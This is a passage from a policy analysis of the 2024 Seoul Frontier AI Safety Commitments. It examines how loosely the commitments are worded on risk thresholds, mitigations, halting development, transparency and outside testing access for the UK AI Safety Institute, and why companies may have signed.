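| VI. Governance | To keep to paragraphs I to V, with roles and sufficient resources | What counts as sufficient; who approves decisions | Firmer on resources, less specific on structure |

The two documents' different standing complicates the comparison. The British paper was a set of options that no company had accepted, while sixteen companies publicly agreed to the Seoul text, including its recommendations.

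### Testing before and during training

Paragraph I requires a company to assess a model's risks before deploying it. The company must also do so before and during training, but only "as appropriate", and it decides when that is.

In its Emerging Processes paper, the UK government had asked for an assessment before development without qualification, and wrote "as appropriate" only about the rest of the model's life. The Seoul drafters made a general promise of assessment across a model's whole life, but used "as appropriate" to qualify it for training.

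Testing only before release leaves a gap, because somebody could steal a dangerous model, or the company's own staff could use it, months before the public gets it. The Seoul drafters didn't define "deploy". The British paper counts internal use as small-scale deployment, and a company that followed that definition would assess a model before giving it to staff. Another company could reasonably read the word to mean public release. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* calls it regrettable that the text didn't mention internal deployment, since much of the risk might come from a developer using its AI to build more AI.

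Some flexibility makes sense because there is no model to test before training. British officials had suggested testing earlier or similar models to learn how dangerous abilities grow with model size. The company would then test the new model at fixed checkpoints during training, and could pause or adjust training if the results were bad. This approach wouldn't suit a company that adapts somebody else's trained model. The Seoul drafters could have written an exception for such companies, but chose a phrase that gives every company the same freedom.

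They hedged more on outside testing. Companies "should" consider the results of external evaluations only "as appropriate". Paragraph I does not oblige a company to let outsiders test its model.

### What counts as a threshold

Under paragraph II, a company must set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. The drafters didn't specify who decides what is intolerable. In practice the company does, because it sets the thresholds, though paragraph II recommends input from trusted actors.

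Under the Seoul commitments, a company whose model reaches a threshold for "intolerable" risk looks for safeguards, and it has to stop only if it can't find any that are good enough. The requirement to stop is conditional, although the word "intolerable" suggests a ban. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces the idea of intolerable risk partly to arms control, where governments prohibited chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines outright because they considered some risks too serious to manage.

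The note attached to the word "thresholds" lets companies define them in at least four ways:

- by **capability**, such as whether a model can help a novice plan an attack
- by **an estimate of risk**, such as the expected number of deaths a year
- by **the safeguards in place**, such as how often testers get past the filters
- by **deployment context**, so that a model could be acceptable for vetted laboratories but not for anonymous users

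The drafters added "and/or other relevant risk factors", so the list is open-ended. The text also doesn't specify how many thresholds a company needs or which dangers they must cover.

Capability thresholds are the easiest to test, but they measure risk only indirectly. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), a GovAI paper published the month after the summit, found that companies were increasingly defining thresholds by capability, and that it was unclear whether those thresholds kept risk to an acceptable level. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* proposes that companies also state the most risk they will accept in each field, ideally as a probability and a severity. The Seoul text doesn't commit companies to giving such a figure.

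The note ends with the line that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but the drafters didn't specify who should be able to do this. British officials had set a stricter test in 2023, under which several observers with the same information would agree on whether a threshold had been breached. Pistillo (2025) cites that test in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* when discussing complaints that company thresholds are too loose. One example is the phrase "meaningfully improved assistance" in OpenAI's policy on weapons, which informed observers could interpret differently. That phrase could satisfy the Seoul note as long as OpenAI itself can judge whether the threshold has been breached, but it would probably fail the British test.

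The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argued in its *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that thresholds help create accountability by establishing "concrete standards for acceptable levels of risk". They can do this only if the company writes them concretely enough for outsiders to notice when a model has passed one.

Paragraph II of the Seoul text calls for more explanation than the British paper, in which officials had suggested only that companies might publish their thresholds. It says companies should explain how they chose their thresholds and give specific examples of situations where the risk would be intolerable. Both are recommendations, but a company that followed them would give critics concrete claims to dispute.

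Thresholds should also align with relevant international agreements that bind the company's home government. This requirement had little immediate effect. A treaty against biological weapons may be relevant, but it doesn't specify how much help from a model is too much, and ministers didn't agree to start developing shared AI thresholds until the next day. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reads the ministers' plan as a sign that governments were willing to challenge limits companies had set for themselves. The alignment clause gave governments a way to do so, although it says only that thresholds "should" align with the agreements.

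### An invented example

The companies and numbers in this example are invented. Alder and Birch each have a copy of the same model and want to release it to the public. They share the results of a trial in which people with basic training in biology try to plan a biological attack. With only a search engine, 20% of them produce a workable plan, compared with 60% with the model.

Alder uses a capability threshold. Under its framework, the risk becomes intolerable, unless mitigated, once a model enables at least half of such people to produce a workable plan. The model has passed that point. Alder adds filters, but its testers keep getting past them, so it concludes it can't keep the risk below the threshold and doesn't release the model.

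Birch uses a numerical estimate of risk. Its framework allows a model to add no more than ten expected deaths a year. To work out the figure, Birch uses the formula that Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, apply to misuse:

*expected harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success*

An attacker has to get through every stage, so the chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each one. Birch assumes that someone with a workable plan has a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing the remaining practical stages.

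| | Search engine only | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of a workable plan | 20% | 60% |
| Chance of completing the remaining stages | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Deaths per successful attack | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Expected deaths per year | 2 | 6 |

The model adds four expected deaths a year, which is below Birch's limit, so Birch releases it without adding any safeguards.

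Both companies comply with the Seoul text. Each has set a threshold by a method the note allows, and can explain it and give examples. Each has also assessed the model before release and acted on the result. Paragraph IV requires Alder to stop but doesn't apply to Birch, because the model hasn't reached a threshold by Birch's measure.

Birch's decision depends on the chance that an attacker completes the remaining stages, which nobody has measured. If that chance is 1 in 2,000, the model adds 20 expected deaths and exceeds the limit. Anterola and colleagues found the real evidence too limited to support a numerical limit for biological risk. They also warn that treating a stage as a single obstacle understates an attacker's chances if there are several ways around it.

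Alder may still be wrong, because it may be withholding a useful model that adds little danger. Anterola and colleagues point out that even a great deal of help with planning may barely raise the overall chance of success while the practical stages remain very difficult. A numerical threshold also isn't always more permissive. Birch would have reached its threshold too if its limit had been one expected death a year, and Alder could have released the model if it had set its threshold at 70%.

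Anterola and colleagues compared the cyberattack thresholds in company policies published in 2025. OpenAI's "high" level depends on what a model can do, whereas Google DeepMind's threshold depends on additional expected harm at severe scale. The same model could therefore reach OpenAI's threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's.

### Who decides that the safeguards are enough

Under paragraph III, a company must explain how it will choose and apply mitigations. British officials had wanted companies to commit in advance to specific mitigations for each threshold. The Seoul approach lets companies adopt better safeguards as they are invented, but it also lets a company decide what is adequate after it has seen the test results and has a product ready to release.

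Paragraph IV then lets companies develop and deploy further "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". The companies make this assessment themselves, and the drafters didn't set a standard of evidence for it, so a company that is barely persuaded may go ahead. The word "would" also allows a company to rely on a forecast, whereas in the British paper the company would put the agreed safeguards in place and reassess the remaining risk before deploying the model.

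The company therefore judges a question on which it may have a lot of money at stake. According to the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), companies may underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below their thresholds. The survey also says that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds and governments should be able to enforce them. But the company knows its model best and has full access to it, and a voluntary text couldn't give anyone else the legal power to block a release.

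The drafters also didn't say what a company should do when it can't tell whether a model has reached a threshold. Paragraph IV applies if a model "poses risks that meet or exceed" a threshold, but tests often don't settle whether it does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records that in 2025 several developers announced that new models had triggered early warnings, or said they couldn't rule out a breach. Under the Seoul text, a company in that position may assume the model has reached the threshold and add safeguards, or it may keep testing and treat the threshold as not yet reached.

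### The promise to stop

In the final sentence of paragraph IV, the firmest in the document, the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations can't keep its risks below the thresholds. The sentence isn't qualified by "should" or "as appropriate", and it makes no exception for a company that believes its rivals are more dangerous.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* calls the promise to stop "a strong pre-commitment" that puts preventing an emergency ahead of commercial pressure to deploy. In May 2024, Computer Weekly reported it as a promise not to develop or deploy systems whose risks companies can't sufficiently mitigate. That summary omits the thresholds, which determine how strict the promise is. A company that sets a very high threshold may never expect to have to stop.

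The promise is easier to apply to deployment than to development. A company can test a finished model and decide not to release it. To avoid developing a dangerous model at all, it has to see the danger before or early in training, when paragraph I makes assessment optional. A company that skipped those early assessments would have to halt further development once it discovered the problem, but it would already have the model.

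The text is also unclear about models already in use. Suppose users find a way around a model's safeguards a month after release, and the risk rises above the threshold. Paragraph IV requires the company to have a procedure for this, and Paragraph V says it should monitor whether its safeguards still work and add more as needed. But neither expressly requires the company to withdraw the model. British officials had asked companies to prepare to reduce access to deployed models, and warned that nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the weights.

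The Seoul text is firmer on stopping than the British paper's request to prepare for a pause or Google DeepMind's framework of 17 May, which allowed extra protocols instead of stopping. Neither the White House pledges nor the G7 code tied a halt to a threshold.

In the British paper, officials had asked companies to consider a model's potential benefits when assessing its risks. The drafters dropped this request, and keeping it might have weakened the halt. Paragraph I doesn't mention benefits, and paragraph IV contains no exception for a model useful enough to justify exceeding the threshold. A company could still consider benefits earlier, when it decides how much risk to call intolerable.

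### Investment and internal governance

In paragraph V, the companies promise to invest continually in assessing risk, defining thresholds and making mitigations work, but the drafters set no minimum. The companies will also "contribute to and take into account" emerging best practice, international standards and science. They don't have to follow those standards, so a company could consider a new standard for thresholds and keep its existing thresholds.

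Paragraph VI commits the companies to "adhere" to the first five paragraphs. The word matters because paragraphs III and IV are largely promises to write things down. Paragraph IV, for instance, calls for processes that companies "intend to follow". The drafters evidently expected companies to act on what they published, since paragraph VIII has companies explain how outsiders take part in assessing "their adherence to that framework". That makes it hard to sustain a very narrow reading of paragraph IV, under which a company could publish a process in good faith, later ignore it, and claim to have done what it promised.

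Companies must assign roles, responsibilities and "sufficient resources" for internal governance. Officials' 2023 governance suggestions had not included adequate resources, but they had included more concrete measures that the Seoul text leaves out, such as board approval and separating the staff who take risks from those who check them. A signatory could put the same executive in charge of launching a model and deciding whether it has reached a threshold.

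### Changing the approach later

In the opening passage, the companies say that their approaches to meeting the three outcomes "may evolve in the future" because the science is changing. If their approaches change, the companies "will provide transparency on this, including their reasons, through public updates".

There are two plausible readings of how much may change. On the narrower one, a company may revise its methods but must still meet the outcomes, which include effectively managing the risks of its models. It could replace a poor test for biological risk, but it couldn't abandon thresholds. On the broader reading, which relies on the words "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", anything in those paragraphs may evolve, including the promise to stop. The text doesn't settle which reading is right, and no outside body has authority to interpret it.

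Even on the narrower reading, a company may move a threshold without advance notice, outside approval or a waiting period. A company whose model is about to reach a threshold could therefore decide the threshold was too cautious, raise it and publish an explanation. Paragraph IV refers to "pre-defined" thresholds, which suggests that a company shouldn't change one after a model has crossed it, but a new threshold would also be pre-defined for the next test.

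The duty to give reasons is still a constraint, and a firmer one than before. British officials had expected companies to refine their thresholds periodically but had not asked them to explain each change publicly. Under the Seoul text, a company that loosens its approach has to announce the change and defend it. If it claims that the science has moved on, researchers can check. It may find it harder to say publicly that it made the change because a competitor was about to release first.

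### Why might the drafters have left these points open?

Each open provision could be a concession to companies, a response to immature science, or an attempt to fit existing policies. No draft or participant confirms any of these explanations, and more than one may apply to the same clause. Still, some fit the available evidence considerably better than others.

| Open provision | A concession to companies? | Immature science? | Fitting existing policies? |
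|---|---|---|---|
| Testing in training "as appropriate" | Possible, since officials had earlier asked for assessment before development | Partly, since nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet | Unlikely, since Anthropic and OpenAI already promised tests during training |
| Any basis for thresholds | Weak evidence, since officials had already allowed several methods | Likely, since estimates of severe risk were unreliable | Likely, since the three policies differed |
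| No specified mitigations | Possible, since officials had asked for them in advance | Partly, since future models may need new safeguards | Partly, since Google DeepMind hadn't yet matched safeguards to capabilities |
| Companies assess the remaining risk | Possible, since it keeps governments out of release decisions | Partly, since there was no agreed way for outsiders to check | Likely, since all three policies left the decision to the company |
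| Approaches may "evolve" | Weak evidence, since officials had expected thresholds to change | Likely, and the text gives this reason | Likely, since all three companies expected to update their policies |

Setting thresholds was scientifically difficult. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) identified six basic challenges and recommended substantial revisions to the companies' frameworks. In aviation, regulators can require that the chance of certain catastrophic failures stay below one in a billion per flight hour. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI: Insights from the AI Action Summit* describes a session during the Paris summit where experts from AI companies and other industries discussed why AI developers can't easily use similar limits. AI systems are new and keep changing, there is little data on past accidents,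 and people use the same system for many purposes. Some participants weren't persuaded, because the nuclear industry had also been new when people began discussing thresholds for it.

Immature science explains why the commitments contain no numbers better than it explains why they don't say which risks need thresholds. The drafters could have required every company to set a threshold for biological weapons without specifying where it should be. A wish to fit existing policies doesn't explain the omission either, because all three covered biological weapons and cyberattacks. Ministers named biological and chemical weapons the next day. The drafters may have wanted a short text, or thought a fixed list would date quickly or suit some of the sixteen companies badly.

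Better measurement also wouldn't settle who should set the thresholds. Participants at the Paris session acknowledged that thresholds involve value judgements about how safe is safe enough, and that putting a number on the risk can hide this. Even with a perfect estimate of a model's danger, somebody would have to choose how much of it the public should bear, and the Seoul commitments left that choice to the companies.

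The simplest explanation for the note on thresholds is that the commitments had to fit existing policies. The note let Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep theirs. The UK government had said in October 2023 that several companies were already putting capability scaling into action, so officials knew they had existing practice to build on. But this explanation applies to only three signatories. The other thirteen had no finished policy to protect, and a looser text may have suited them because they didn't yet know what they could do.

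The case that officials made a concession is strongest where the Seoul text is looser than their own earlier guidance, as it is on training and on choosing mitigations in advance. The case is weak for the threshold note, which gives companies about the same freedom as the earlier British paper. Officials had written there that companies' risk evaluation "may use multiple methods", including probability estimates and qualitative assessments of capabilities.

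Officials may have obtained a firm promise to stop by letting companies set the thresholds, since a company can accept a strict promise more easily if it chooses when the promise applies. But Anthropic and OpenAI had already combined firm limits with thresholds of their own choosing before Seoul, so the drafters could have adopted that combination without any bargaining.

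## What was left open on transparency and outside scrutiny?

Each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether its models stay below them, so outsiders can check those judgements only if the company gives them information. The third outcome of the Seoul commitments addresses this by having companies promise to be "appropriately transparent" to outsiders, including governments.

### What a company may keep from the public

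In paragraph VII, companies promise to be open with the public about how they carry out paragraphs I to VI. In AGORA's copy of the text, a company may withhold information if publishing it would "increase risk" or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit".

Companies are therefore expected to publish by default. The exceptions apply only "insofar as" publishing would do harm, so a company should hold back the harmful part and publish the rest. For example, if its testers find that a model helps with a difficult step in making a pathogen, the company could withhold the exact questions and answers, which might help an attacker, but still report that it ran the test, roughly how the model did, and which safeguards it added. Computer Weekly described the exceptions more broadly at the time, reporting that companies "will not have to provide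 any information" where they apply.

Commercial sensitivity alone doesn't justify withholding information, because a company has to weigh it against the benefit to society. The grammar is ambiguous about whether the same weighing applies to risk. If it does, a company should publish a result that would slightly increase risk but be very useful to the public. Otherwise, even a slight increase in risk is a reason to withhold the result.

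Either way, the company itself weighs the harm of disclosure against the benefit, and it has an incentive to overestimate the damage to its business. Outsiders can't easily dispute its conclusion because they haven't seen the information. The commitments also don't call on companies to say when they have withheld something, so readers of a thin report can't tell whether the company left information out or had little to report.

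There is only weak evidence that the commercial exception was a concession to companies. In the Emerging Processes paper of October 2023, British officials had already allowed for commercially sensitive information and had asked companies only to consider publishing summaries, which is less than the Seoul signatories promised the public.

Officials also had their own reasons for discretion. Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2024) records that on 17 April 2024 the minister Michelle Donelan declined to tell the Commons which models AISI was testing because that was "highly commercially sensitive information". Officials who took that view could have written the exception without any prompting from companies. Her answer also suggests how widely a company might apply the exception, since she treated even the names of models as commercially sensitive.

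Under paragraph VII of the Seoul text, companies "should still share" with trusted actors the more detailed information they can't publish, but only "as appropriate". In a 2023 paper, British officials had wanted companies to notify the authorities when a model met a threshold and again before deployment. Paragraph VII includes neither notice, so it is looser than the 2023 paper about informing governments, though it is firmer about informing the public.

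### Outside involvement, "if at all"

Under paragraph VIII, companies must explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments, academics and civil society take part in assessing the risks of the companies' models, the adequacy of their safety frameworks, and whether the companies follow those frameworks.

A company could satisfy paragraph VIII by writing that outsiders take no part in assessing its models' risks, the adequacy of its safety framework, or its adherence to that framework, and it wouldn't have to give a reason. But it does have to address all three. A company that invites academics to test its models but lets no outsider check whether it follows its framework should have to disclose that. Critics can then compare it with competitors that allow such checks.

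The words "if at all" fit awkwardly with the opening passage, where the same companies affirm that they will implement "internal and external red-teaming". A company that keeps that promise must involve some outsiders in finding risks, but they could be paid contractors, who may be less independent than the groups listed in paragraph VIII.

The 2023 British paper recommended external verification, such as independent audits, but at Seoul companies promised only to disclose whether anyone outside was involved. This is clearly weaker than what officials had recommended, though it is not known whether companies asked for the change.

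The British government had argued strongly for outside testing. At a hearing of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 8 November 2023, the DSIT official Emran Mian warned of commercial pressure in the rush to market and of companies "marking their own homework" (*Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023).

Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the Bletchley summit, gave the same committee a more specific reason, that companies don't know enough about the most extreme cyber and biological threats to test for them properly. He added that OpenAI could spend six months testing GPT-4 because it had no significant competitor, and that the commercial pressure to release its next model early would be very large. Paragraph VIII still allows a company to assess its models without outsiders, provided it discloses this.

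### Whose government?

The drafters gave governments a role at four points in the numbered paragraphs. Each time, they used the term "home governments", meaning the governments of the countries where the companies have their headquarters.

| Paragraph | The home government's role | Strength of the wording |
|---|---|---|
| I | Testing models, or naming other bodies whose test results the company considers | "should", "as appropriate" |
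| II | Giving input on thresholds | "should", "as appropriate" |
| II | Joining international agreements with which thresholds align | "should" |
| VII | Receiving details the company can't publish, directly or through an appointed body | "should", "as appropriate" |

None of the four is a firm obligation. But the UK government wrote in its press release that companies "will take input from trusted actors including home governments as appropriate" when they define thresholds, although the signatories had agreed only that they "should" do so.

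These clauses gave no role to the British government, which co-hosted the summit and had built the first AI safety institute, because it was not the home government of any signatory. Google counts as American, even though its laboratory Google DeepMind is based in London.

AISI could still gain access if a company chose to treat it as a trusted actor, or if a home government named it as a suitable tester under paragraph I. But the commitments don't oblige any company to let AISI test a model or see unpublished results.

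For an American company such as OpenAI, the formula refers to the US government. In October 2023, President Biden had already ordered developers of the most powerful models to report on safety testing, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's later report, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024). The home-government clauses therefore added little to those developers' existing obligations at the time of signing.

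Information given to the US government might then reach the UK government. In the UK Government's copy of the Seoul Statement of Intent, ten countries and the European Union agreed that their cooperation might include sharing, "as appropriate", information about the capabilities and risks of models. Britain and the United States had also announced a testing partnership in April 2024. Neither arrangement gives AISI a right to information from the companies themselves.

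Zhipu.ai would share its unpublished details with the Chinese government, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute would share theirs with the Emirati government. Neither government joined the Statement of Intent, so it doesn't provide a way for them to pass those details to the British government. Even if a Chinese and an American company follow paragraph VII in the same way, their governments may not share what they learn with each other.

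### The testing agreement reached at Bletchley

Before Seoul, AISI's hopes of testing unreleased models rested largely on a plan that governments and companies had agreed at a session at Bletchley on 2 November 2023. Ten countries, the European Union and nine AI developers took part in the session, and all nine later signed the Seoul commitments.

The written outcome, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is less definite than later descriptions of it. Governments recognised that they had an increasing role in making sure outsiders evaluate frontier models "developed within their countries". They wanted tests before and after deployment, covering national security, public safety and harms to society. But no company promises in the statement to give AISI access to a model. The participants expressed only a "shared ambition" to put the outcomes into practice.

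Other official accounts describe firmer commitments. According to the UK government's summary of the summit, companies agreed to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of their next models. In the same document, the government welcomed companies' commitments to work with AISI on testing before deployment. At the hearing six days later, Clifford said more specifically that companies had agreed to work with governments to test their next generation of models for the most extreme risks before release.

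He also told the committee that the agreement was "not a law" and that companies could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

Clifford said three leading laboratories had agreed during the summer to provide access to their models, but officials were still negotiating the detailed contracts, which he called "hugely complex" because of commercial secrets, intellectual property and security. Britain wanted to test each model in the form the public would get, so a chatbot could be tested as a chatbot, while a model whose weights the company planned to publish would need fuller testing. It was not asking for the model weights. AISI also wanted assurance that developers would not use its test questions in later models.

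### The dispute over access

By February 2024 there were signs of friction between the companies and AISI. China Daily relayed a Financial Times report in which unnamed sources close to the companies said the companies had no legal obligation to change or delay a product because of AISI's tests. The sources also urged AISI to work faster.

Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, replied on LinkedIn that companies had agreed that governments should test models before release, and that AISI was "putting that into practice". A government spokesperson said testing was already under way and welcomed "ongoing access" to the most capable models. The two sides' positions were compatible, because a company can allow a test and still insist on being free to ignore the result.

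In April, Greg Clark, the committee's chair, asked Donelan in the Commons whether AISI had received the access agreed at Bletchley and whether developers had changed their models on request (Parallel Parliament). Donelan replied that AISI was testing models before and after deployment, in line with the Bletchley agreement, but gave no names.

Two days later, on 19 April, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had allowed AISI to test a model, Gemini, before release. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had yet to give access to unreleased models, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's summary of the article. The summary covers four of the nine developers, so it doesn't establish what the other five had done.

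Donelan's answer and Politico's report could both be true, since testing just one Google model before release would have supported what she told the Commons. On 20 May, the day before the Seoul announcement, AISI published test results for five models that were already publicly available. That fits Politico's account but doesn't confirm it, because AISI may have kept its results on unreleased models private.

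Computer Weekly raised the problems with access when it asked DSIT about the Seoul commitments, but the department's published reply didn't address them.

In its report of 28 May, the committee wrote that the lack of access would, "if true", undermine AISI's mission. It asked the government to identify the models AISI had tested before deployment, summarise the findings, and disclose whether any developer had declined to make a change AISI requested. It also asked the government to name any developer that had refused access and give the developer's reasons for refusing.

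A new government replied in January 2025. According to a summary by the law firm Wiggin, it planned legislation to put AISI on a statutory footing and, fourteen months after Bletchley, was still working to secure access agreements with developers. The legislation was meant to strengthen AISI's role in leading "voluntary collaboration", which suggests that ministers were not then planning to compel companies to hand over models.

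Access appears to have improved since then. In October 2025 the DSIT minister Kanishka Narayan wrote that AISI had tested more than 30 models since its creation, still through voluntary collaboration. In a May 2026 debate published by Westminster Brief, a government speaker claimed that AISI had "engaged with all the frontier companies" before they deployed models, including Anthropic over its Mythos model. "Engaged with" could mean less than a full test, but Britain still seems to have obtained much of what the Seoul text doesn't promise through separate agreements.

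### Can the dispute explain the wording?

None of these sources links the access dispute to the wording of the Seoul commitments, although Computer Weekly reported both in an article that asked whether voluntary promises were adequate, and the committee discussed both in the same chapter.

The home-government formula probably didn't originate in the dispute, because the Bletchley statement already contained the idea in November 2023, months before Politico's report. Governments at Bletchley took responsibility for models "developed within their countries". They also protected the responsibilities of countries where companies deploy a model, and planned to share test results with those countries when they could do so safely. The Seoul text gives those countries no such role, although that role was the more important one for Britain, which has many users of American models.

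The Seoul text also has no promise of government testing before deployment. Clifford had hoped that every developer close to the frontier would eventually join the Bletchley agreement "or something like it". Seven companies that had not taken part in the Bletchley session, including IBM, Samsung Electronics and Zhipu.ai, signed at Seoul without making an equivalent promise. Companies that were slow to give AISI access may have resisted repeating the promise. Officials may equally have thought the Bletchley agreement was still in force and seen no reason to reopen it.

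Another possible explanation is that officials wanted signatures from companies in rival states. Few Chinese companies could promise to share unpublished safety information with British or American officials, and few American companies would agree to share theirs with Chinese officials. A company in either country could more easily agree to share it with its own government.

Clifford's testimony gives this explanation some support. He said Britain had invited only "like-minded" countries to the Bletchley session on testing because the tests were intrusive and the participants had long cooperated on security. He thought Chinese models would be a matter for the Chinese government and were unlikely ever to be tested under the same regime as Western ones. British officials therefore knew that a promise of access for foreign governments would be hard to extend to China. They also valued the wide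 range of countries at Seoul, which DSIT's spokesperson emphasised to Computer Weekly.

But Clifford was describing Bletchley, and he left his post two days after the hearing. The idea of leaving each model to the country that produced it came from a session with no Chinese participants, so it can't have begun as a way of attracting Chinese companies. It also follows ordinary legal practice, in which a government has the most authority over companies based in its territory. The drafters may have kept the idea at Seoul partly because it suited a more varied list of signatories, but no source confirms this.

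### What the text leaves out

Several common methods of outside scrutiny are missing from the commitments, though some have a weaker counterpart.

| Missing from the text | Nearest provision |
|---|---|
| Independent audits | Explaining whether outsiders assess the company's adherence to its framework |
| Guaranteed access for outside testers | External red-teaming, on terms the company sets |
| A duty to report incidents, with a deadline | Working "toward information sharing" |
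| A duty to tell a government that a model has reached a threshold | Sharing further details with trusted actors "as appropriate" |
| Regular public reports | Public transparency, with no schedule |
| A body that checks compliance | None |

The Seoul text sets no deadline for reporting incidents, and it doesn't define an incident or specify whom a signatory must tell. If criminals used a signatory's model in a serious cyberattack, other developers might need to know within days so they could look for the same misuse. The company might eventually describe the attack in a public update, but it could wait months to do so.

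No body checks compliance, so that job falls to researchers and journalists. They can criticise how a company interprets vague terms such as "as appropriate" or "disproportionate", but only from what it publishes. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international report on AI safety, welcomed the companies' promise to halt dangerous models. He told reporters that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany the voluntary commitments.

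Access to more models would not have been enough for AISI to fill this gap. The committee's report quotes the institute as saying that it is "not a regulator", doesn't certify any system as safe, and takes no responsibility for decisions to release one. AISI could find a dangerous capability and tell the developer, but the developer would decide whether the model had reached the company's own threshold.

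## Did the flexible wording win signatures, and what did it cost?

Of the sixteen companies that signed in May 2024, three had finished scaling policies. The group included both closed and open-weight developers. Fixed thresholds or a list of compulsory tests would have suited some of these companies much worse than others. The drafters let each company set its own thresholds and choose its own tests, which plausibly helped attract signatories.

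Cohere is probably the best example. In the UK government's press release, its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, named disinformation, data security and bias among the most pressing concerns. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had built their policies around other dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Because the drafters didn't define "severe risks", Cohere could sign without adopting anyone else's list. According to METR, Cohere's later framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outcomes and insecure code. Cohere therefore used the freedom the wording gave it, though it might have signed a narrower text too.

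Other companies' statements are also consistent with loose wording. Najwa Aaraj described the Technology Innovation Institute as "committed to open source its large language models", which the commitments allow. Brad Smith of Microsoft wrote that the industry must keep adapting its frameworks to the science, and OpenAI similarly welcomed "refining approaches alongside the science". Gillian Hadfield, a University of Toronto professor with no company's interests to protect, also praised the "flexibility to allow for change".

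Like all the quotations in the release, this is weak evidence about bargaining, because a company could have praised a clause whether it had fought for it or barely noticed it. When Meta's Nick Clegg called for streamlined initiatives, he was looking ahead to the next summit, not commenting on the wording. The release also includes no quotations from companies that declined to sign.

Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, reports that the creators of the commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit, after realising how much their support would matter. Only Zhipu.ai signed in May. Singer doesn't name the others or explain why they didn't sign, and he cautions that they didn't necessarily lack interest. But flexible wording alone was evidently not enough to get them to sign.

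### Other reasons to sign

A company could also have signed for the publicity. Two governments would name it alongside its largest competitors in their announcement, and some executives used their quotes there to promote their companies' work. Clegg mentioned Meta's new Llama 3 model, and Anna Makanju mentioned OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

Signing also required little of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because each could point to a policy it had already written. And any company might have hoped that a voluntary promise would make legislation look less urgent. Dan Hendrycks, then a safety adviser to xAI, said the commitments would help lay the foundation for "concrete domestic regulation", and Christina Montgomery of IBM endorsed "effective regulation". Such statements don't rule out this motive, because a company can praise regulation in general and lobby against a particular bill. The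 Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts grade nine AI companies, concludes that reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverge from their companies' positions on legislation. That is consistent with a wish to forestall regulation, but it describes conduct up to 2026, not the reasons for signing in 2024.

These explanations are compatible, and a single company could have had all four motives. Different evidence would support each.

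| Reason for signing | Evidence that would support it | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Loose wording | A firmer draft that companies rejected, or companies that signed this text and refused a stricter one | No public draft; mixed evidence from the EU's code of practice |
| Publicity | Companies that signed just before a summit and did little afterwards | MiniMax and 01.ai fit this pattern |
| Low cost | Internal advice that existing policies already met the terms | Plausible for three of the sixteen |
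| Forestalling regulation | Lobbying papers from 2024 that cite the commitments as a reason not to legislate | No such papers in the public record of the drafting |

The EU's code of practice offers a rough test of the first explanation, because it is stricter about thresholds. The passage that METR reproduces requires companies to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta declined to sign the code, which fits the idea that Meta accepted the Seoul text because it was looser. But Mistral AI signed the whole code, and xAI signed the chapter on safety and security.

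The test is imperfect because the code helps companies comply with binding law, a reason to sign that didn't exist at Seoul. Meta may also have objected to parts of the code unrelated to severe risks. Even so, because Mistral signed the code, it is hard to argue that the company would have signed only loosely worded commitments.

### How many companies published a framework

The number of signatories with published frameworks depends on what counts as one. In December 2025 METR listed twelve of the twenty: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's web page tracking the signatories, lists six that had published nothing: 01.ai, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. METR put IBM and Samsung in neither group. An earlier METR list had eleven frameworks,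 including a draft from xAI but none from Nvidia, so progress after the first months was slow.

No 2026 count of all twenty signatories appears to be available. The Future of Life Institute gathered evidence on seven of them up to 3 June 2026 and found that five had published frameworks, while Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu.ai) still had not. It judged that Anthropic and Meta had put most of their frameworks into practice and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were still doing so. It based Anthropic's rating on the company's own survey answers.

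All twelve frameworks in METR's count describe safeguards for deployed models and some form of accountability, but only nine set capability thresholds. The Seoul text lets companies define thresholds in other ways, so the other three companies didn't necessarily break a promise by leaving them out. The frameworks' treatment of stopping is more revealing, because paragraph IV of the Seoul text covers both development and deployment.

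| Conditions for halting, in METR's comparison | Companies |
|---|---|
| Both development and deployment | Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Deployment only | Amazon, Naver, xAI |
| Development only | Magic, Nvidia |
| Neither | Cohere |

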